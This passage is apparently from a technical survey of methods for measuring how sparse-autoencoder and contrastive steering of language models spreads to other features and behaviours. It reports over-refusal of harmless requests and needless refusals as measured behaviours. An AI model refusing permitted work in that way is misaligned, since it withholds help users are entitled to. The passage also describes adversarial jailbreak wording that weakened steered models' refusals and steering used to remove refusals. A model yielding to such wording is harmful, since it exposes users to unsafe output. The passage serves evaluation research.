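Disclaimers nearly disappear at both ends of the strength range, but a straight line fitted to these rates falls by only 9 percentage points per 1,000 units of strength. The slope alone would therefore understate the feature's effect.

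On eight new questions, the rates were 0%, 8%, 23%, 2% and 0%. The pattern was similar, and no question was an exception at either extreme. However, only 23% of unsteered replies contained a disclaimer, so steering may have had few to remove on some of these questions. A straight line fits the effect of another Qwen feature better. Philosophical vocabulary appeared in none of the replies at −1,000, half at zero, 99% at 500 and 92% at 1,000.

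In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents looked for SAE features that represent Portuguese. The activations of many chosen features distinguished Portuguese text well, but only a small fraction of the features reliably steered the model's replies. When the researchers steered replies to six instructions, including a sum, a poem and an explanation of gravity, the features chosen by four of the agents scored zero for Portuguese on all six. A tester who reported only the wrong-way share would give these features 0%, the best possible score, even though they failed to steer the replies into Portuguese.

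### Running the test

1. **Choose prompts that leave room for change.** The behaviour should be able to become both more and less common. If the model never replies in Portuguese without steering, no prompt can show a decrease.

2. **Choose a score.** Logit differences work when the answers are known in advance, while free text usually needs a judge model and a separate check of coherence. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge may mistake for the target behaviour, for example by scoring it as hallucination. Simple checks can miss the problem. At a strength of 500, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's standard detector flagged none of the 96 replies from the disclaimer feature, but only 12 were varied and free of repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering.

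3. **Fix the target and the sign.** If a feature's label is doubtful, a tester can first look for its effect. *Many Are My Names* has a judge compare 12 steered replies, three for each of four prompts, with unsteered replies to the same prompts and identify the most coherent change. The tester should then score that effect on new prompts. Choosing the sign after seeing the scores makes the results look better than they are. With ten prompts and slopes that are positive or negative at random, picking the better sign gives an average wrong-way share of 38% instead of 50%.

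4. **Sweep the strength and fit a slope for each prompt.** The strengths should lie on both sides of zero and within the range where the text stays coherent. Plotting the scores shows whether a line fits. With free text, the tester also needs enough replies, because random variation can reverse small slopes. Suppose a behaviour appears in about half of replies and the tester collects 12 replies at each of five evenly spaced strengths from −1 to 1. A true slope of 5 percentage points per unit would come out negative nearly 30% of the time.

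5. **Report the whole distribution.** This means a plot of the slopes, their median and the wrong-way share, with uncertainty based on the number of prompts. Several replies to one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. If none of eight prompts moves the wrong way, the true share could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. With 300 prompts, the limit falls to 1%.

6. **Repeat the test on reworded prompts and in new domains.** The layer, strengths and sign should stay the same. New domains could include other subjects, free text and, as in Yang and colleagues' work, other languages. For reworded prompts, the tester should report how many slopes change sign as well as how far the average falls.

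## Measuring how far a change spreads to other features

A feature can have the same effect in every text and still disturb much of the rest of the model. To measure the disturbance, a tester steers the feature at one layer and records which features change at a later layer. Deciding which changes are faults is harder, because a working feature is supposed to change some later features.

### From two runs to a score

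The tester runs the model on the same text with and without steering, each time passing the later layer's activation through that layer's SAE. Subtracting the unsteered feature strengths from the steered ones gives one change, $\Delta u_j$, for each later feature $j$. The tester keeps only the changes in a fixed feature panel $P$, so that the effect of every steered feature is measured on the same later features. Duan's panel for Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 frequently active features, about 3% of the later dictionary.

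Measuring how steering changes a sparse autoencoder's features requires encoding the activations with and without steering, then subtracting the feature strengths. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) argues that encoding the steering vector alone can mislead. For example, suppose a feature's strength is the encoder's reading minus 1, or zero if that is negative. If the reading is 2 and steering adds 0.5, the strength rises from 1 to 1.5. Encoding the steering vector alone gives a reading of 0.5 and a strength of zero, which misses the increase. It also can't show a decrease, because feature strengths are never negative.

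Two summaries of the changes are common. One counts the features that move by more than a threshold $\tau$, and the other is the total size of the movement:

$$C_\tau = \sum_{j\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\Delta u_j| > \tau\,\big], \qquad M = \sqrt{\sum_{j\in P} \Delta u_j^2}$$

Duan averages each measure over contexts and also divides it by $E$, the average size of the effect on the logits. The main collateral score is $C_{0.05}/E$, where $C_{0.05}$ is the number of features that move by more than 0.05.

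The two summaries measure different things. In the table below, three very different patterns have the same movement size. The last column gives an effective number of moved features, $(\sum_j \Delta u_j^2)^2 / \sum_j \Delta u_j^4$, which has the same form as the effective rank used earlier for effect vectors.

| Changes in the panel | Count above 0.05 | Movement size | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
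| One feature by 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 100 features by 0.1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 625 features by 0.04 | 0 | 1.0 | 625 |

The count misses the third pattern completely. It also can't distinguish three features that move by 0.06 from three that move by 6.

Duan's results for GPT-2-small show why it helps to have several summaries. The features that Duan predicted would steer cleanly moved 12.1 panel features past the 0.05 threshold on average, and those predicted to steer badly moved 15.1. The effective numbers, for which Duan gives no formula, were almost identical (23.3 and 23.4), while the movement sizes were 0.33 and 0.42. The second group seems to have disturbed about as many features as the first, but by larger amounts, so more of them passed the threshold. The threshold counts alone would have suggested a difference in breadth.

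### How the score depends on steering strength

Suppose a panel has five features, which change by 0.30, 0.06, 0.04, −0.08 and 0, and the effect size is 2. Three of the changes exceed 0.05 in magnitude, so the score is 3/2 = 1.5 features per unit of effect. The table shows how the score changes if a stronger or weaker intervention scales all five changes and the effect size by the same factor.

| Push | Changes | Count | Effect size | Count per unit | Movement size per unit |
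|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.15, 0.03, 0.02, −0.04, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Original | 0.30, 0.06, 0.04, −0.08, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Double | 0.60, 0.12, 0.08, −0.16, 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

Movement size per unit stays the same, but the normalised count falls in both directions because the count changes by whole features while the effect size grows smoothly. Just above one-sixth of the original push, a single feature passes the threshold and the normalised count is about 3.0, the worst score of all. Just below that point, the score is zero. Dividing by effect size therefore doesn't prevent sufficiently weak steering from getting a perfect score.

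A threshold that grows with the effect would solve this problem. If it is set at 0.025 per unit of effect, it equals 0.05 at the original strength, 0.1 at double that strength and 0.025 at half. Three features exceed the threshold at each strength, so the tester can report the count without dividing it by anything.

Duan's strength sweep in GPT-2 shows a similar rise and fall. The score for features predicted to steer cleanly rose from 0.76 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 1.71 at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 2$, one of the two groups scored 1.64, lower than either group's score at $\alpha = 1$. The gap between the groups was statistically significant at the two lower strengths but not at the highest ($p = 0.20$). A ranking of features by this score may therefore hold only near the strength at which it was measured.

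The absolute values in the sweep also conflict with Duan's main results. At $\alpha = 1$, the clean group scores 3.49 in the main table but 1.71 in the sweep, although the groups are supposed to be the same. Their consistency scores nearly match (0.610 and 0.603). Duan doesn't explain the difference, but a smaller panel in the sweep could produce this pattern, because it would lower the count without affecting the logits. The trend within the sweep is still informative, but its values are not comparable with those in the main table.

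In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. It barely moved until the rotation passed a certain angle. A test inside this flat region would find little spread even if stronger interventions spread widely. The flat region is more pronounced when more layers separate the intervention from the measurement, so it may matter less for Duan, who read the features one to four blocks after the intervention.

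The useful range of strengths can also be narrow. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature for the health effects of coffee that worked well at a factor of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8. Other features had no visible effect until a factor of 10 or more.

### What dividing by effect size does

Normalisation is meant to avoid penalising features with strong effects, but it can change the conclusion. In one of Duan's comparisons in Pythia-70M, the features predicted to steer cleanly moved more panel features than those predicted to steer badly (26.9 against 22.6). They also had larger effects on the logits (38.0 against 32.6), so the ratios of count to effect were about equal (0.71 and 0.69). The raw counts are more useful to someone who plans to use the same $\alpha$ for every feature, and the ratio to someone who will adjust $\alpha$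 until each feature has the same effect.

The effect size in the denominator includes any uniform shift of the logits, so a feature that adds one looks cleaner than it is unless the tester first subtracts the mean logit change. The tester can instead divide by the square root of the KL divergence, which ignores uniform shifts and grows in proportion to $\alpha$ when the intervention is small.

A tester can also avoid the ratio by choosing a separate strength for each feature. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) set the strength of each steering vector so that the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5. This compares vectors at equal overall disruption rather than equal intended effect. A vector that disturbs many features reaches the limit at a lower strength $\alpha$, so some of its spread appears as a smaller $\alpha$ instead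 of a higher count of disturbed features.

### Choosing the threshold and the panel

Because the two runs use the same text and involve no random sampling, even a tiny difference between them is usually real. The threshold is meant to exclude changes too small to matter, and what counts as small varies between features. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, found that the maximum strengths of features in GPT-2-small vary widely. They concluded that no single absolute threshold would suit all features, and called a feature active when it reached 20% of its own maximum. Duan's fixed threshold counts a change of 0.06 whether the feature peaks at 0.5, where the change is 12% of its range, or at 60, where it is only 0.1%.

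The same problem affects comparisons between models. Duan's groups moved 12 to 15 features in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, but the size of the movement was about 0.3 to 0.4 in GPT-2 and 1.9 in Gemma. If the counted features accounted for all of the movement, each would have moved by roughly 0.1 in GPT-2 and 0.5 in Gemma. Steering may disturb Gemma more, or the features in its SAE may just have larger values.

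Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had a related difficulty when measuring the model's response. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but the most sensitive directions produced up to about 70 times the response of the least sensitive, so some never reached the threshold and others crossed it after a very small change along the direction. They switched to a separate threshold for each pair of directions. For a feature panel, the simplest equivalent is to divide each change by the feature's maximum or typical strength, then report counts at several thresholds.

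Some types of SAE can increase the number of features that appear to change. In a TopK SAE, when steering brings one feature into the top K, another drops out. The tester then counts two changes, even if the model's activation contains as much of the second feature as before.

A panel of frequently active features gives stable measurements, but it leaves out rare features, which could be involved in some of the most worrying side effects. A feature for describing self-harm or for recognising a test, for example, may be active in very few encyclopedia passages. Very common features can also be hard to interpret. When Chalnev and colleagues steered one feature, the feature that changed most by far had no clear pattern and was active on 45% of tokens. It would be better to sample common, occasional and rare features separately, add any that are important for safety, and report a score for each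 group.

### Changes that the feature is supposed to cause

A simple count of the other features that change includes a feature's normal consequences as collateral change, such as the effect of the flame on the meat in the gas-grill example.

Chalnev and colleagues measured how steering changes the text a model writes. For each feature of an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they generated 896 short passages with steering. They fed the text back through the model, read the SAE features at the same layer and subtracted each feature's average strength in unsteered text. Steering with a feature for months made the model write years. The ten largest changes included features for the last digit of a year and for the third digit of a year in the 2000s, but not the month feature itself. This is because the month feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year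 often comes next. Similarly, steering with a feature for the word "say" raised a feature for "hello".

Steering a feature sometimes works only because it changes other features in later layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) studies prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. Many features that steered the model well reduced its attention to the correct answer in the next layer, but activated other features that increased it in a later layer. Counting those later features as collateral change would penalise an intervention for the changes that make it work. The result is also a reason to measure at several later layers, since the next layer alone may be misleading.

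The simplest effect to expect from steering a feature is a change in its copy at a later layer, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward and the later SAE may have its own feature for the same concept. If the panel contains such a copy, the intended change adds to the collateral score. Balcells and colleagues, using the same family of SAEs as Duan's GPT-2 experiments, followed a "panic" feature through the first six layers of GPT-2-small, with correlations of at least 0.96 from one layer to the next. However, more than half of the features had no match with a correlation of 0.95 or higher in the next layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

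To measure how much of the change comes from this direct route, a tester can add $\alpha d_f$ to the unsteered activation at the later layer and encode the result. Any features that change are responding to the added vector itself. The rest of the change in the full steering run comes from the blocks in between. This test doesn't show which changes are faults, because a feature that responds directly could be a copy of the steered feature or an unrelated feature whose direction happens to overlap with $d_f$.

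### Separating expected consequences from collateral change

One approach is to estimate the expected changes from ordinary text, by measuring how much stronger each later feature is, on average, when the steered feature is stronger. Suppose each unit of the month feature goes with 0.4 units of a year feature and no change in a recipe feature. If steering the month feature up by one unit raises the year feature by 0.5 and the recipe feature by 0.2, subtracting the expected changes of 0.4 and 0 leaves 0.1 and 0.2 as collateral.

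Using co-occurrence to estimate how far a change spreads assumes that features occur together because one causes the other. They may instead have a common cause, as when a text about Paris activates features for both France and the Eiffel Tower. Balcells and colleagues tested the assumption by removing single features in GPT-2-small and measuring the effect on features in the next layer. They compared these effects with four measures of how closely the features' activity was related. On average, removing a feature had a larger effect on features whose activity was more closely related to its own, but all four measures were weak indicators of causation.

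The comparison also needs a lot of text. For one pair of layers, at least 96% of feature pairs were active together at most ten times in 2 million tokens, and 86% still were with 10 million. In Duan's 2,048 GPT-2 contexts, an average feature is active at the measured position only about 18 times, which is far too few to establish what normally accompanies it. Features that are active almost everywhere accompany almost every other feature, so counting how often both are active is not enough. The tester should also compare their strength with and without the steered feature.

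A second approach uses a known circuit, a map of which features affect which others when the model performs a task. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding such maps. Changes in features downstream of the steered feature in the circuit count as expected, and other changes count as collateral. A circuit is better evidence than co-occurrence because its links are causal, but the approach assumes that the circuit is complete and that the same links operate in the test texts. A circuit for one task is also of little use for texts on other subjects. Where no circuit is available, the tester can remove the feature from texts where it is naturally active and treat the later features that weaken as its normal consequences.

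The third approach measures how much the panel changes under arbitrary interventions of the same size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran this kind of control on the model's output, steering with up to 50 random directions of equal length and with an unrelated SAE feature at the same strength. Applied to a panel, the method identifies later features that respond to almost any intervention, and whose changes are therefore little evidence about the steered feature. The method assumes that random directions disturb the model in the same general way as a real feature does.

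Completely random directions fail that requirement because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes using the difference between two activations, either real ones or random ones that vary in the same way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a similar control by averaging 30 differences between randomly paired activations. They also found that models respond more to directions for concepts such as gender than to mixtures of two such directions. Their fitted curve implies that an even mixture needs a push about 5% larger for the same response, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction alone. Using a random direction as the control may therefore underestimate the disturbance that a harmless feature normally causes.

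A change that exceeds the random baseline also isn't necessarily a fault. For example, the year features should exceed it when someone steers the month feature. The random control helps remove general disturbance, and the first two approaches help classify what remains. A sensible report would give the total number of changes, the number that match the feature's normal consequences, and the number that don't.

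The number that matters depends on the purpose. The year digits are supporting evidence for someone testing the label "months before a year", but they are unwanted, even if they follow naturally, when the goal is to make the model mention January without adding dates.

### Redundant features

As with the pointer-like features, removing one feature may change little when others have the same effect. Balcells and colleagues point out that two "sibling" features can both appear to have no influence on a later feature, even though each activates it.

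Adding a feature can miss different consequences. Balcells and colleagues found sets of features whose activity resembled logic gates. A feature for web browsers was active when either of two earlier browser features was active. One for Estonia was active only when two earlier features were, one for the Baltic region and another for place names. These patterns come from correlations, but if they are causal, an intervention on one of the earlier features, A, would have these results:

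| The later feature needs | Remove A when both are active | Add A when both are inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | No change | Turns on |
| Both A and B | Turns off | No change |

Neither operation reveals both kinds of link. To find redundancy, a tester can remove A alone, B alone, and then both together. If the joint removal changes a later feature much more than the two single removals combined, then each feature was compensating for the other's removal. Testing every pair is impractical in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, but a tester can start with features that are often active in the same texts.

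Averaging the results can also hide an effect. Balcells and colleagues averaged the change in each later feature over tokens and then took the absolute value. If a feature rises by 0.2 on half of the tokens and falls by 0.2 on the other half, the result is zero. Duan takes the absolute value in each context before counting, so a feature that rises in some contexts and falls in others still counts every time.

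### What the later SAE can miss

The later SAE reconstructs only part of the activation, so some of the change may not appear in any feature. If $\Delta h$ is the change in the later activation and $W_d \Delta u$ is the part that the whole dictionary accounts for, the missing share is

$$\frac{\|\Delta h - W_d\,\Delta u\|^2}{\|\Delta h\|^2}$$

If the change has length 10 and the part the SAE leaves unexplained has length 6, the missing share is 6²/10², or 36%. A low count of other changed features would then be weak evidence that the feature is contained. The share exceeds 100% when the SAE's reconstruction of the change is less accurate than predicting no change.

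When a feature had no counterpart in the next layer, Balcells and colleagues checked whether its direction was present in the part of the activation that the next layer's SAE failed to reconstruct. They saw no evidence of this, and suggested that the features might have split or merged. The result is mildly reassuring, but it concerns features that disappear naturally in GPT-2-small, not changes caused by steering.

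Splitting also makes counts depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for French and steering raises it by 0.12. A larger dictionary may replace it with features for French food, law and sport. If each rises by 0.12, the count goes from one to three. If they instead share the change equally, at 0.04 each, the count falls to zero. Duan's dictionary-width check changed both the steered SAE and the later SAE, so it doesn't isolate this effect. Counting groups of panel features that are usually active together, instead of single features, would make the score less sensitive to splitting.

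*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that steering a feature whose direction has many close neighbours also activates those neighbours. Much of the measured spread may be harmless duplication if the neighbours are fragments of the same concept, but it is real collateral change if they represent different concepts. The tester has to look at the features to find out which is the case.

### Measuring the change where it is made

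Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral change without a later SAE. They compare the activation before steering, $h$, with the activation after it, $x$, at the same layer. Collateral damage is the expected squared change along non-target feature directions $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot(x-h))^2\big] = (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[v v^\top]$$

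Nobody has a complete list of the model's feature directions, so in practice they replace $\Sigma$ with the average of $h h^\top$ over ordinary activations. For simple addition, $x - h = \alpha d_f$ and the damage becomes

$$\alpha^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(d_f\cdot h)^2\big]$$

Steering therefore scores worse along directions where ordinary activations tend to be large. This replacement no longer excludes the target direction, so a feature can score badly just because the model uses it often.

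The measure has no threshold, so small changes to many features add up. It is computed before the later layers respond, so it avoids the problem of expected consequences but can't detect whether those layers amplify or suppress the push. Because it grows with the square of $\alpha$, dividing it by the square of the effect size, rather than by the effect size itself, makes it independent of strength as long as the effect grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

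Nguyen and colleagues found that collateral damage in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct correlated negatively with accuracy on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Their data points came from two steering methods at different strengths. Stronger steering tends to raise the damage score and lower accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with strength would correlate strongly with accuracy in this test. A more demanding test would compare different features at equal effect size and check whether steering those with higher damage scores does more harm to the model's other abilities.

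## Measuring how far a change spreads to other behaviours

Changes in later features matter to most users only if they alter what the model writes. A cross-effect matrix measures changes in the writing directly. It has a row for each behaviour that a tester steers and a column for each behaviour that a judge scores. Each entry is the change in the column's behaviour when the tester steers the row's behaviour. Entries that pair a behaviour with itself measure efficacy, and the others measure collateral change.

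### Building the matrix

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* built a matrix for each of three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. Examples include showing empathy, asking clarifying questions, making the smallest possible code change and refusing borderline requests. The procedure has six steps.

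1. **Find a direction for each behaviour.** The study averaged the differences in activation between about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. These are contrastive vectors, not SAE features.
2. **Check that the direction works.** A behaviour gets a row only if steering moves its own score in the intended direction. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 behaviours passed. The rest stayed in the matrix as columns, because steering something else can still change them.
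3. **Generate replies.** The study used six sets of 16 prompts, five strengths within the range where text stayed coherent, and four samples at each strength. That makes 1,920 replies per steered behaviour and about 128,000 per model.
4. **Score every reply on every behaviour.** A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated most behaviours from 1 to 4. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge puts 60% on a rating of 2 and 40% on 3, the score is 2.4.
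5. **Fit a slope for each prompt and average the slopes.** The slopes work like those used earlier to test consistency, with the judge's score in place of a logit difference.
6. **Test each entry against chance.** An entry counts as a side effect only if its average slope is large relative to the variation between prompts.

If $\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of behaviour $j$'s score on prompt $p$ when the tester steers behaviour $i$, the entry and the reported shift are

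$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \beta_{ijp}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

where $P$ is the number of prompts and $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths. The range runs from negative to positive, so $\Delta_{ij}$ compares the strongest push away from a behaviour with the strongest push towards it. Someone who starts from the unsteered model and pushes in one direction should expect about half that shift.

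### One entry, worked through

Suppose a tester steers humour and wants to know what happens to empathy. The invented scores below are averages over four samples.

| Prompt | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Slope | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message from a grieving user | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −9.5 | −0.76 |
| Complaint about lost work | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −4.5 | −0.36 |
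| Bug in a sorting function | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request for a birthday poem | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.28 |

The range is 0.08 wide, so each shift is the slope times 0.08. The average slope is −2.6 and the average shift is −0.21.

To test the entry, the tester divides the average slope by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the slopes (5.6) divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With four prompts the result is −0.9, which could easily arise by chance. With 96 prompts and the same average and spread, it would be −4.6, a value very unlikely to arise by chance.

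A matrix also involves thousands of tests. Gemma-3-4B's had 3,432 entries, so a 5% threshold would flag about 170 even if steering had no side effects. The study used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold so that false positives should make up no more than about 5% of the flagged entries. It flagged 1,124 entries, at a p-value threshold of about 0.016.

### What the matrices contain

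Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for the average steered behaviour. The median side effect was a shift of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. In Gemma-3-4B, 7% of side effects exceeded half a point, compared with 22% to 23% in the other two models. The largest side effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering the model to explain its policies clearly when it declines a request, which raised initiative (making unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points.

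The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was measured than on which was steered, so some behaviours change regardless of which one is steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in side-effect size, while the steered behaviour explained 5% to 15%.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, every entry is the product of two numbers, one for how much the steered behaviour makes the model elaborate and one for how strongly the measured behaviour responds to elaboration. Steering towards fuller replies brings more examples, suggestions and background, and steering towards short replies reduces all three. A tester who finds 30 side effects may therefore be seeing many consequences of one large change in how much the model elaborates.

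Longer replies could produce such a pattern if the judge gave them higher scores for their length. The study removed the part of each score that reply length predicted in unsteered text, and the pattern still accounted for 71% to 76% of the variance. But for 43% to 50% of the significant entries, most of the shift came from something other than this pattern, particularly for safety behaviours in the two Gemma models.

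Side effects also depend on which of two behaviours the tester steers. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Almost all of these reversals held up when retested pair by pair. The cosine similarity between two steering directions can't predict them on its own, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

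### How far to trust the scores

Random directions shifted scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Sampling noise or an erratic judge is therefore unlikely to have produced the side effects, though the check covered only six cells and one random seed. The result is weaker evidence that the side effects are specific to particular behaviours, because most meaningful directions might make replies fuller or shorter. As with feature panels, directions built from randomly paired activations would be a better control.

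The matrices were fairly reproducible. Matrices built from separate halves of the prompts had entries with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and at least 99% of the 100 largest effects in each half had the same sign in the other. Differences between prompt sets were much less reliable. Once each pair's average effect was subtracted, the remaining variation between sets had a correlation of only 0.28 across the two halves in Gemma-3-4B. The matrix is therefore more reliable for judging whether humour reduces empathy overall than for comparing that effect between customer support and coding.

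A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over 34,840 ratings. This correlation pools ratings of different behaviours, so some of the agreement may only reflect that both judges find clear explanations more common than jokes, for example. Agreement within a single behaviour, such as which replies are more empathetic, could be lower.

The comparison with human ratings is less encouraging. Only four of the 15 behaviours reached the study's pass mark, a rank correlation of 0.70, and the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. One of the study's authors rated 20 replies for each behaviour, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. With so few replies, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. People also disagree with one another. Yang and colleagues, who use a different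 judge, cite a check in which the correlation between judge and humans (0.58) was about the same as between humans (0.57). Until larger human studies exist, it is safest to treat the entries as changes in a language model's ratings.

### What other tests count as "other"

A matrix covers the behaviours on its list. Other tests cover a narrower set, so they take fewer resources to run and are often more sensitive to the side effects their designers expected.

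RAVEL, the dataset that supplied the city questions for the Gemma 2 2B study, contains questions about several attributes of each entity, such as a city's country and language. Its score averages the share of questions about the target attribute that get the new answer and the share of questions about the other attributes that keep the old one. An intervention that changes the country 80% of the time and preserves the other attributes 70% of the time scores 75%. Doing nothing scores 50%, because it preserves all the other attributes. Replacing everything the model represents about Paris with what it represents about Tokyo also scores about 50%, because the other attributes change along with the country.

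This definition is strict. If a model places Paris in Japan, it is sensible for it to also place Paris in Asia, but RAVEL counts the new continent as a failure. A feature panel has the same problem when it counts a feature's normal consequences as collateral change.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, sort the other behaviours by how closely they relate to the target. They define three kinds of specificity:

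- *General specificity* means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
- *Control specificity* means that closely related behaviours stay the same.
- *Robust specificity* means that those related behaviours still stay the same on unusual or adversarial inputs.

In their main experiment, they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The closely related behaviour was refusing harmful requests. The adversarial test added wording designed to get past refusals, using 25 such prompts with 100 harmful requests. They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

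The models mostly kept their general abilities, and the share of safe replies to plain harmful requests changed by −10 to +5 percentage points. With the adversarial wording, the share of safe replies fell by 5 to 30 points for every method in every model, even though the training data included harmful requests paired with refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%.

The methods did well on plain requests partly because Goyal and Daumé had tuned them for that test, choosing the steering strength that best separated harmless from harmful requests on validation data. They had not tuned them on the adversarial wording. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found that this wording moved the activations for harmful requests close to those for harmless ones, which may explain why steering affected both. The evidence for this shift is a two-dimensional plot of one layer.

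A second experiment had a similar result. Steering made models rely more on information in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. They still answered well without any added information, but irrelevant passages misled them more often.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, use a broader list of nine safety-related areas, which they test with 18 datasets. They steer five of these areas: refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of social bias. They then measure all the others, including flattery, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. Their collateral score, which they call entanglement, is

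$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$ and $N$ is the number of datasets outside the steered area. Squaring prevents a gain on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another. If one score rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1, the average change is zero and the entanglement is 0.1. Squaring also gives large changes more weight. A shift of 0.4 on one of 17 datasets has the same score as a shift of about 0.1 on all of them.

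Across five methods and three main models, social behaviours such as flattery changed most, along with moral and political judgement. Entanglement for these behaviours exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models, while for reasoning it stayed below 2%. Some individual changes were much larger, with social behaviours worsening by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in one model and to the right in another, so results from one model may not hold for others.

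Siu and colleagues normally discard any steering setting that changes next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Removing this limit made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled entanglement. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target cases reversed much of this increase, except for bias, where too many prompts triggered steering.

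They also rank methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement, which can place weak interventions too high. One method for reducing bias in Qwen2.5-7B had a ratio of 8.4, while one for removing refusals in Llama-3.1-8B had 7.9. But the bias method closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, while the refusal method closed more than half. Readers need the effectiveness and entanglement scores as well as the ratio.

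*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) covers fewer behaviours and tries to explain the spread. It looks at refusal, jailbreaks and sycophancy in chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and represents each behaviour as a subspace (a small set of directions) instead of a single direction. It measures the overlap between two subspaces by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between their best-aligned directions. For example, two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5.

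Side effects tended to be larger between behaviours with more overlap. They were also larger when the steered behaviour's subspace lay closer to the one that captures the model's final decision, such as whether to refuse or comply. The study found asymmetries in these effects, with some behaviours affecting many others while others remained more isolated. Overlap can't explain why steering A affects B more than steering B affects A, because overlap, like cosine similarity, is the same in both directions. Closeness to the decision subspace could explain the difference, because it depends on which behaviour the tester steers.

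### Efficacy against side effects

The most extensive comparison of methods is SteerScope, the test suite that Yang and colleagues used in the study mentioned earlier. It applies 15 metrics to 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The targets are 500 concepts, and each method has to make the model bring a concept into its replies. The metrics cover:

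- efficacy, which is how clearly the reply expresses the concept, from 0 to 2
- eleven side effects, covering relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness, social bias (two metrics), jailbreaks and needless refusals
- how well the effect carries over to other languages
- how much the method depends on the amount of training data, and on which examples it gets.

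The suite divides each of the eleven side effects by the range of its metric, then averages the results. A composite of 0.12 means the metrics worsened by an average of 12% of their ranges. For methods with an adjustable strength, Yang and colleagues plot this composite against efficacy at every strength, so a method can't look harmless merely because it was tested at a low strength.

On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more clearly than a good prompt also caused more side effects. The prompt was an instruction to include the concept, written by another model. Some steering methods did express the concepts more clearly, and their strength is easier to adjust, so they may still be worth the extra side effects to someone who needs a strong effect. Methods that learn their interventions by gradient descent generally had better trade-offs than those that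 compute a direction directly from activations.

The result doesn't depend much on giving the eleven side effects equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. When the weights were drawn from across all combinations or were close to equal, in at least 99.8% of cases no method beat prompting on both efficacy and side effects. When a few metrics had most of the weight, this was still true in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might reach a different conclusion, since the methods ranked quite differently on needless refusals than on most other metrics.

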